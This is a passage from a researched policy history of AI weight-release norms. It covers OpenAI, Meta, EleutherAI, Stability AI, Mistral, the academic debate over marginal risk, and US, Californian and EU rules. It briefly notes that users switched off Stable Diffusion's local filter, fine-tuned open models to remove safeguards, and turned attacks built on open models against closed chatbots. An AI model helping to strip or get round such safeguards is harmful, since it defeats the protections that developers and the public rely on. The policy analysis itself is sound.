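Google's behaviour is the better evidence for a safety motive, because the company wasn't selling access to LaMDA or Imagen. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, said that ethical concerns were the main reason for holding LaMDA back, that her managers were genuinely worried, and that Google was sceptical of using generative models even in its own products. A company that only wanted to keep a tool from its rivals would presumably have used the tool itself. But Google's caution may have come from fear that an offensive chatbot would embarrass it, rather than from concern for the public.

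Other release decisions followed commercial interests more closely. AI21 sold access to its models, so it had an obvious reason to withhold the weights of Jurassic-1. Nvidia withheld the weights of Megatron but published the training code, which encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Neither model could be used to flood a website with fake comments or was likely to earn as much as GPT-3, so OpenAI's decision to release them but withhold GPT-3 is consistent with both concern about misuse and commercial interest.

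OpenAI's private emails, which came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, also give mixed evidence about its motives. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that as the company got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports. That was more than four years before OpenAI had an API to protect, so the company didn't invent its case against openness to defend a product. But TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes another part of the email, where Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. OpenAI's early openness was therefore partly self-interested.

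### Principles without a rule on weights

Whatever their motives for withholding powerful models, developers could still have agreed that others should do the same. In 2021, Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic urged the leading developers to set norms for others to follow, according to Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022). A year later, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022).

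The three companies asked developers to prohibit harmful uses and enforce the prohibition, test their models and document the weaknesses, consult widely, and share what they learned about safety. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic welcomed the document. The companies did not ask developers to withhold weights, and they hoped the principles would be useful to those who published theirs. But most of the enforcement measures they suggested, such as rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity, work only if the developer hosts the model. The supporters OpenAI quoted included nobody from EleutherAI, BigScience or Meta, the main developers of open language models at the time.

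OpenAI also avoided prescribing hosting, saying in its March 2022 post that it was sharing lessons, not suggesting that everyone should take the same approach. In 2019, by contrast, its staff had campaigned for staged release and offered their legal agreement as a model. Hosting met two of the tests for a norm, since it had adopters and a public justification, but its leading adopter did not ask others to do the same.

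Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022) wrote in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that the community "currently lacks norms on release". They thought it was a problem for each developer to decide alone, since one unsafe release could cause significant harm. They proposed a review board that would consider researchers' requests one at a time, each for a particular model, purpose and form of access. Norms would develop from the board's decisions, much as common law develops from cases. A developer could still overrule the board, but would have to do so openly. The board would have had no role when a developer chose to publish its weights without asking anyone.

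### EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience

Several groups wanted to do just that, and they produced increasingly large open models.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Open download, permissive licence |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Open download, permissive licence |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Open download, permissive licence |
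| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | By application, for non-commercial research |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Open download, licence with restrictions on use |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | About 1 billion | Open download, licence with restrictions on use |

EleutherAI, an online collective of mostly volunteer researchers, made the first three. Its founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The group set out to replicate GPT-3 and published its models' weights, its code and the Pile, a large collection of training text. EleutherAI argued that independent researchers needed access to large models to study them, including for AI safety. Liang and colleagues cite Leahy's point that a sufficiently detailed paper may already give a well-funded group everything it needs to misuse a model. If so, withholding the weights mainly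 stops people with less money.

The history of GPT-3 supports him to some extent. EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for the best training settings for its largest model, so it based them on the ones in OpenAI's paper. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* says they were held back mostly because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be. OpenAI withheld the weights, but its paper showed these rivals, its strongest, how useful the model was.

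Meta's researchers built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, and justified releasing it by arguing that restricted access had kept others from studying how large models work and making progress on problems such as bias and toxic output. They published the smaller versions, the code and a logbook of the training run, but gave the largest version only to approved researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta accepted that access should depend on who was asking, but it gave those people the files instead of an API. It used a similar arrangement for LLaMA in 2023. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of the Rethink Priorities study, finds that before OPT, groups mostly got the weights of a model like GPT-3 through their own incremental research, whereas afterwards the main route was for someone to replicate the model and publish it.

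BigScience, a project led by the company Hugging Face, was the most ambitious attempt to develop a model openly and collectively. More than 1,000 researchers took part, in over 30 working groups on subjects ranging from the choice of data to the carbon footprint, according to Solaiman. The researchers said that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large language models and that they wanted to change that. They used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model that writes in 46 human languages.

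BigScience also tried to keep some control through its licence. Anyone could download BLOOM and use it commercially, but they had to accept a list of forbidden uses, including breaking the law, spreading disinformation and giving medical advice, and had to pass the same restrictions on to anyone they gave the model to. Because this kind of "responsible AI licence" restricts use, it doesn't meet the usual definition of open source. It gives the owner a legal claim against users who break the rules, but the owner has to find them first. The licence probably has more effect on companies with lawyers than on people planning fraud, who are unlikely to worry about it.

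These groups behaved like norm entrepreneurs for openness. Whereas OpenAI had described publication as a danger in 2019, these groups said secrecy was dangerous because it left a few companies to examine their own products. When they argued that restriction itself was wrong, they challenged the validity of restraint. But Meta, with its application process, and BigScience, with its licence, disputed how to apply restraint, and neither said that developers should ignore misuse.

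OPT and BLOOM also help to separate OpenAI's safety motives from its commercial ones. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 partly because similar models were already public, and by July 2022 that reason applied at least roughly to GPT-3 as well. Anyone could download a model of the same size, though BLOOM did not match GPT-3 on every task. OpenAI still withheld the weights, which its API business explains better than safety alone does. The two-year gap between GPT-3 and OPT is weak evidence of a norm against releasing weights, because training such a model cost millions of dollars and few groups could try.

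### Stable Diffusion

Image generators were much cheaper to run. Academic researchers in Munich and the start-up Runway developed Stable Diffusion with computing power from another start-up, Stability AI. Stability AI first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022) and planned a public release within weeks. The weights leaked before the official release on 22 August 2022. The staged release took about two weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

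Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model's safeguards, which were a licence like BLOOM's, a notice that users were responsible for ethical and legal use, and an adjustable filter to remove unwanted images. Users could switch the filter off because it ran on their own computers. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. OpenAI, by contrast, ran DALL-E 2's filters on its own servers and blocked the model from making images of public figures.

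Stability AI said it wanted to help people communicate and be creative, and the release brought some benefits immediately. Willison (2022) pointed out a week later that people could run the model on their own machines and use the images commercially. Researchers could also alter the model, and they soon built tools such as ControlNet, which lets an artist guide an image with a sketch or a pose.

The harms took longer to document. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity noted that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. This was possible with Stable Diffusion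 and its descendants, but not with DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion made this harm possible sooner, though not all of it is marginal risk from that one release, because other open image models might well have appeared later.

Openness also let outsiders find part of the problem. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, the public list of web images from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine DALL-E 2's data in the same way.

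Stability AI soon tried to be more cautious about releases, with little success. In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 while Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. The next month Stability AI released version 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of the training data, an early case of capability filtering. Users complained about the results, and many kept using 1.5.

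Restraint on image models arguably failed at this point, in the sense that it no longer protected anyone. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of DALL-E 2 and Imagen private, but one start-up, Stability AI, was enough to make a capable image generator available to everyone only four months after DALL-E 2. The release caused controversy among AI researchers, and Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, asked the White House to act. This did little harm to Stability AI, which announced $101 million in funding in October.

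OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI or someone else did. In the email, which Willison (2026) reproduces from evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The second aim is commercial, though the first could be about safety. Either way, Altman evidently did not think a model of GPT-3's ability was too dangerous to publish.

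His colleagues were divided. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes text messages from 2022 in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source work was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to reach more developers and stay ahead of competitors, but objected to rushing out a model within weeks just because Stability AI was about to publish a similar one. OpenAI released no such language model that year. In November it launched ChatGPT, which people could use only through its website.

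## The LLaMA leak, Llama 2 and the case for open weights, 2023 and 2024

Two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta's researchers openly released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with a public demonstration. Scientists soon found that it cited papers that didn't exist and explained the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta closed it down after three days of criticism. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, Goldman (2024) describes how the episode made the company more careful with its next model, LLaMA.

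Meta's executives argued in early 2023 about how openly to release LLaMA. According to The New York Times (2023), the legal and policy teams reminded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and warned that Meta would be blamed for whatever people did with an open model. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, had long argued that openness would attract outside developers and improve Meta's technology faster. Meta chose a partly open release.

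### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for the weights, Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it set these terms to prevent misuse. It said it was sharing the weights because limited access held back research, much the same reason it had given for sharing OPT-175B a year earlier.

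LLaMA was more tempting to copy than OPT. Its four versions ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, so people needed much less computing power to run them. LLaMA still matched or beat GPT-3 and other far larger models in tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

Meta gave the model to about 4,000 outside researchers, who could each copy the files. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta sent websites copyright takedown notices but defended its approach, saying it "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, later compared the attempt to keep the model private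 to Swiss cheese.

After the leak, Meta's access restrictions mostly limited people who chose to follow them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was in "the worst place of all", because the general public still couldn't use it legitimately, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, though by then anyone could download LLaMA itself.

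Jack Clark, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and had since co-founded Anthropic, saw the release as part of a "race to the bottom", away from controlling models and towards spreading them as widely as possible. He thought Meta had a strong incentive to join because open access set it apart from its rivals.

### Two senators object

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They accepted that open models could help research and stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding when a model was too capable to publish.

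The senators pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. The comparison is slightly unfair, because LLaMA was a research model without the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. But the lack of that training also supports the senators' point, since Meta had put few obstacles in the way of anyone who got hold of the files.

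Two senators attacked Meta for failing to keep LLaMA under control, whereas the loudest critics in 2019 had attacked OpenAI for withholding a model. A norm of restraint needs the kind of disapproval the senators expressed, but they weren't Meta's peers, and the researchers and executives VentureBeat interviewed mostly defended the company. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, said the field had no "strong community norms about acceptable practice" and wanted it to develop some. He still considered LLaMA an acceptable risk because it was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones.

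Manning also thought LLaMA had made little difference to the spread of language models, since an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just published a better one, Falcon. This suggests that the leak made such models available months sooner, rather than years. It doesn't show what people did with LLaMA in those months, or whether its popularity encouraged others to publish models.

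### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

The leak had helped the case for a wide release. Goldman reports that the number of developers who wanted the leaked model surprised LeCun and other leaders, and that some people told them it could "create an entire industry". Meta had also received more than 100,000 official requests for access. Its leaders debated the next release every week. Some asked how the company could charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, and what would happen if someone used it for hacking. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research laboratory, wanted a wide release, and Zuckerberg took their side.

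In its announcement, Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer as well as more useful, because thousands of developers could test the models and fix problems together. It also described tests in which its staff and outside experts tried to provoke bad behaviour, and published a guide for developers and a list of prohibited uses. This answered part of the senators' criticism. Meta now accepted that a developer should assess a model before publishing it, but it had moved further away from withholding the weights.

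Llama 2's licence terms protected Meta's business. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. Meta also kept the training data private. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. Clegg told Goldman that the objection reminded him of people who insist only vinyl counts as good music.

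### Mistral and Llama 3.1

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up whose founders included two of LLaMA's authors, dropped most of these conditions. In September 2023 it posted a download link for Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. It did the same in December with a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. But in February 2024 it offered its most capable model, Mistral Large, only through hosted access. Like OpenAI, which published CLIP but sold access to GPT-3, Mistral withheld the weights of the model likely to earn the most.

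Other companies also began to mix open and closed releases. Google published a family of smaller models called Gemma while it kept the weights of its best models private, and Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of its chatbot Grok. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated in 2024 that Meta's Llama was the basis of more than 90% of the open models in use. But using Llama didn't commit developers to publishing their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept the weights of their leading models private.

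Meta took its biggest step in releasing open weights in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Goldman reports that this version matched or outperformed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. That made it harder to defend an open release by saying that the strongest models were still closed.

Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", with the release. He wrote that openness would prevent a few companies from holding all the power, and he predicted that open models would become the industry standard, as the Linux operating system had. In a passage that Hasnain quotes in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he also argued that closing American models to keep China from benefiting wouldn't work, because adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive.

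The risk of theft is a reasonable argument against relying on secrecy to stop a powerful state. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights in general, because publication also gives them to people who could never have stolen them. That November, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, which it had not needed to steal.

### The case for restraint

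In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they worried that models they expected in the near future might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

Their argument starts from the fact that publication is irreversible. If a published model has a dangerous flaw, people who want to exploit it have good reason to keep the old version. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill. A safety test before release therefore doesn't cover the versions that people may later make.

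Seger and colleagues also questioned the comparison with open-source software. Publishing ordinary code tends to help defenders, because many people look for bugs and a bug usually has a clear fix. Flaws in a language model take more time and money to study, often have no simple fix, and may persist in every product others have built on the model.

They recommended that developers assess how others might modify a model before deciding whether to publish it, and look for safer ways to provide the same benefits, such as staged release or special access for researchers. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high. Some of these alternatives were still mostly proposals. A researcher in 2023 could download Llama 2 immediately, but could study the inside of GPT-4 only if OpenAI chose to grant access.

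Much of the case rested on a forecast. Seger and colleagues said that existing models arguably hadn't reached the most dangerous level, and cited Anthropic's estimate that serious help with biological misuse might be two to three years away. They also reported that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in September 2022. Withholding a model may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by only a few years, though that delay is still useful if society can use it to prepare. Seger and colleagues said only that some models should stay closed "at least initially".

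### The case for openness

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness in October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit. The signatories, who included LeCun, accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They rejected the idea that tight corporate control was the only protection against large-scale harm. Like earlier advocates of open models, they mainly disputed that restraint was justified. Basdevant and colleagues cited the statement to support their view that openness needs defending as a global priority.

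*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made a more qualified case. It argued that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do, whereas people can adapt an open model to other views and languages. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending private data to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on it years later, even if the developer has retired it. Kapoor and colleagues also hoped that open models would increase competition and reduce the danger of thousands of products sharing one model's faults.

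Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged limits to these benefits. Researchers who study where a model's biases come from need the training data as well as the weights. Open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip market, and their developers miss out on the user feedback that hosted services collect. The paper also found little large-scale evidence on the economic benefits. Its 25 authors included Pineau and staff from other groups that published models, so some had an interest in the outcome, but they discussed the weaknesses of their case at some length.

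Both papers discuss an experiment in which researchers used open models to develop an attack on safeguards, then found that it also worked on closed chatbots. Seger and colleagues took this as evidence that publishing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. Kapoor and colleagues listed it among the safety research that open models had made possible. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on whether developers can fix such weaknesses before attackers use them.

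### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the disagreement came from assessing open models as if no other tools or sources of information existed. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little if the same information is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for estimating how much an open model adds to a particular kind of misuse, and applied them to fake sexual images of real people.

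| Step | What to establish | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | People already used photo editors and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove known images, but the older tools have spread too widely to control |
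| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Non-experts can make such images far more easily, users can bypass the safeguards, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could cope | Nobody can recall the general models, but platforms can act against versions made for this purpose and against the images |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the analysis assumes | Safer future models won't replace those already in circulation, and people can move to private channels |

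They concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that good defences would be hard to find. This conclusion depends mainly on the fourth step, which identifies a difference between open models and both the older tools and hosted image generators.

Their second example was automatically finding security flaws in software, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the new models as well. Hosting the models would not have helped much either, because looking for flaws is ordinary work for programmers and a company can't easily tell who intends to exploit them. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

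Kapoor and colleagues then examined seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of child sexual abuse images. A study of fraudulent emails didn't examine whether messages written by an open model would get past existing filters. One on disinformation showed that models made false content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably greater. The study on biological weapons made no comparison with information already on the internet. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks was also incomplete, partly because it didn't say clearly who the attackers would be.

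Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Its gaps mean only that it can't show by itself that open models have increased the danger. People who favour restraint can reply that they were never trying to prove that harm had already happened, since by then it would be too late to withdraw the model. The framework doesn't settle whether developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it or critics must show that it is dangerous before objecting. The gaps in these studies are a reason to wait if the burden falls on developers, and a reason to go ahead if it falls on critics.

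The framework has other limits, which its authors acknowledged. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the baseline, which rises as developers publish stronger models. Seger and colleagues avoided this problem by writing about "highly capable" models rather than the most advanced ones, because a model that can cause severe harm can still do so after a better one appears.

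Few developers seem to have fully adopted the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with such baselines.

### The search for common ground

Two meetings in 2024 were meant to make the debate less polarised. In February, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. They agreed that openness comes in several forms and that safety must be a core concern. But most participants came from open-source companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups, and the main result was clearer vocabulary.

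The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held a more varied meeting at Bellagio in Italy in April. Its participants included Elizabeth Seger, Irene Solaiman and people from leading AI companies. They published their conclusions in July, in the same week as Zuckerberg's essay, as *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that open and closed models both had a legitimate place. They thought broad access to the vast majority of models had done no known harm that outweighed the benefits, but that a few current or future models might need "precautionary friction", such as a staged release.

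Bateman and colleagues also said there was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgement tentative and said that small models needed closer scrutiny. The judgement is hard to reconcile with what Kapoor and colleagues found about fake sexual images, unless the benefits of open image generators outweigh that harm or their developers don't count as major companies.

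The Carnegie paper moved the dispute from whether restraint was ever right to when it should apply, which in theory makes a norm more precise. Its signatories agreed that developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, test stronger models more thoroughly and explain their decisions publicly. But they set no threshold and left open who should decide. The paper listed 17 unanswered questions, and its points of agreement bound neither the signatories nor their employers. Zuckerberg could have accepted nearly all of it and still published Llama 3.1 405B. Governments were then also starting to write rules and collect pledges, but they hadn't settled how to handle open weights either.

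### Conviction and strategy at Meta

Like OpenAI's 2019 campaign for staged release, Meta's campaign for open models described the rival practice as dangerous, gathered supporters from companies and universities, and argued its case to the public and to governments. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote another essay, this time with Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek, who also wanted regulators to leave open models alone.

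Some of the people involved had long believed in openness. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its research. Meta had no chatbot to promote then, so LeCun and colleagues such as Pineau fit Finnemore and Sikkink's description of norm entrepreneurs fairly well.

Zuckerberg openly gave more commercial reasons. He wrote that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way releasing a model would for companies that sell access to theirs. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open AI* reports another motive, his frustration with the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps. A free model could stop another company from gaining the same control over AI. Patrick Wendell of the software company Databricks told Goldman that releasing the technology for free was a way to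 prevent a monopoly.

Meta's campaign could have been sincere even though the company benefited from it. Its commitment is easier to judge from cases where openness conflicted with its other interests, and in those cases Meta usually put the other interests first. It restricted LLaMA after the criticism of Galactica, kept its training data secret, and wrote a licence that excluded its largest competitors. It spent billions of dollars on models it then gave away, but it needed them for its own products anyway. On balance, Meta promoted the openness norm effectively, while its own commitment to the norm depended on its business strategy.

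The Decoder reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg thought Meta would have to reconsider openness if AI reached superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people. In January 2024, according to Nover's *Why Meta opened up*, he promised to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". By July 2025 he was writing about the risks of superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this caution with his statement a year earlier that open source was necessary for a good future with AI.

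## Government rules and company pledges from 2023 onward

Three days after Meta published Llama 2, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making safety promises at the White House. Over the next three years, governments produced laws, reports and further pledges that affected the release of weights. Most called for developers to test a model and report on it before publishing it. Very few could have stopped a release, and none required anyone to publish weights.

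### The White House pledges and the 2023 order

In July 2023 the seven companies promised to test their models before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. According to the White House's summary, they should also release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks, so a company that chose to publish its weights had promised to do little more than consider those risks first.

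The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any already available, including GPT-4. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so Meta would not have broken the pledge even if it had released Llama 2 afterwards.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government, but left them free to publish the weights once they had done so. The term meant large general-purpose models that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might escape human control. An interim rule applied the requirement to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, such as DNA sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, who held them and how the model did in safety tests.

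By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (word or word fragment) in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than 40% of the threshold, so the order's reporting rule didn't apply even to this release.

The order set no rule on whether anyone should publish such models at all. It assigned the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study the question.

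### NTIA decides to wait

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July, a week after the release of Llama 3.1. The report found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on publishing model weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave developers free to publish weights while monitoring for signs of danger itself.

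The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, comparing them with closed models, smaller models and other existing technology. It accepted that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and keep hostile states from building on American models. But it expected that restrictions would also make advanced models harder to study and might drive investment abroad, while foreign developers could still publish their own weights. Some commenters thought the US Constitution protected the publication of weights as free speech.

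NTIA also pointed out that restrictions could miss existing harm. People were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models far smaller than 10 billion parameters, which NTIA interpreted as the minimum size in the order's definition.

The agency also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was wise. This argument is reasonable for models that can do limited harm, because the government can learn from the damage and respond. It is much weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The agency conceded that evidence in favour of restricting a model might appear only after someone had built or released it.

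Its answer was a three-step monitoring plan. First, the government would collect evidence, including audits of closed models, because their current abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. It would also track how far open models lagged behind. Second, it would compare the evidence with thresholds set separately for each risk. Third, if a model crossed a threshold, the government could restrict access to it or take some other measure. For example, if a closed model passed a test of dangerous biology skills and open models were a year behind, officials would have roughly a year to prepare defences or write a rule.

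The plan depended on abilities the government lacked. NTIA said that it couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond effectively to them, and the thresholds were still unwritten. The lag between closed and open models might also leave a government little time to agree on a restriction and enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task.

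NTIA in effect put the burden of proof on the critics of open release, at least for the models of 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had left open who should bear it. NTIA allowed that restraint might apply to a later model, so it disputed whether the norm applied to current models, not whether the norm was valid.

### Washington backs open weights

President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, before any government had tried the monitoring plan in full. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan that let developers choose between open and closed release, but called for the government to create "a supportive environment for open models". The plan proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and a campaign to get small businesses to use open models.

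The plan's main new argument was geopolitical. It said that open models might become global standards in business and research, and that those models should be American. NTIA had asked whether the benefits of openness outweighed its dangers, whereas the plan treated open American models as a national asset. Some monitoring survived, since the plan also told agencies to test the most capable models for national security threats, but it didn't say which results would justify keeping a model's weights private.

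This gave the openness norm official support but did not require companies to release their weights, so OpenAI and Anthropic could go on withholding theirs. The argument from national advantage is not a reason to support open models from other countries, and in 2026 American officials and companies were arguing about whether to restrict Chinese ones.

### California's two bills

By then, California had come closer than Washington to requiring restraint by law. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have barred them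 from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

For developers who publish weights, the hardest part of the bill was its treatment of models altered by other people. The final version required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so they could still publish weights. But the original developer kept its duties for an altered version unless someone else spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning the model and used enough computing power to count as its new developer. The original developer would therefore have had to consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them, much as Seger and colleagues had recommended.

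Supporters saw this as ordinary responsibility for a foreseeable danger. Opponents, including Meta and many academic researchers, replied that no developer can predict every use of a general tool, so cautious developers would stop publishing model weights. The outcome would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did so regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

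Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. All developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents. Large developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law treats letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so publishing weights requires the same reports as opening an API.

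SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not itself ban dangerous releases. If a company's framework rules out publishing a certain kind of model, publishing one anyway may be illegal. The company can still rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act gives open developers a legal advantage, but it also gives a regulator some power to stop a weight release. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must normally write technical documentation for the AI Office, which supervises these models, and for companies that build on them. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. They still need a copyright policy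 and a public summary of the training content.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence can't forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Mistral 7B's Apache licence would qualify, but Llama 2's would not, because of its 700-million-user limit. Meta's latest open model, Muse Spark Open, probably fails too. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model free.

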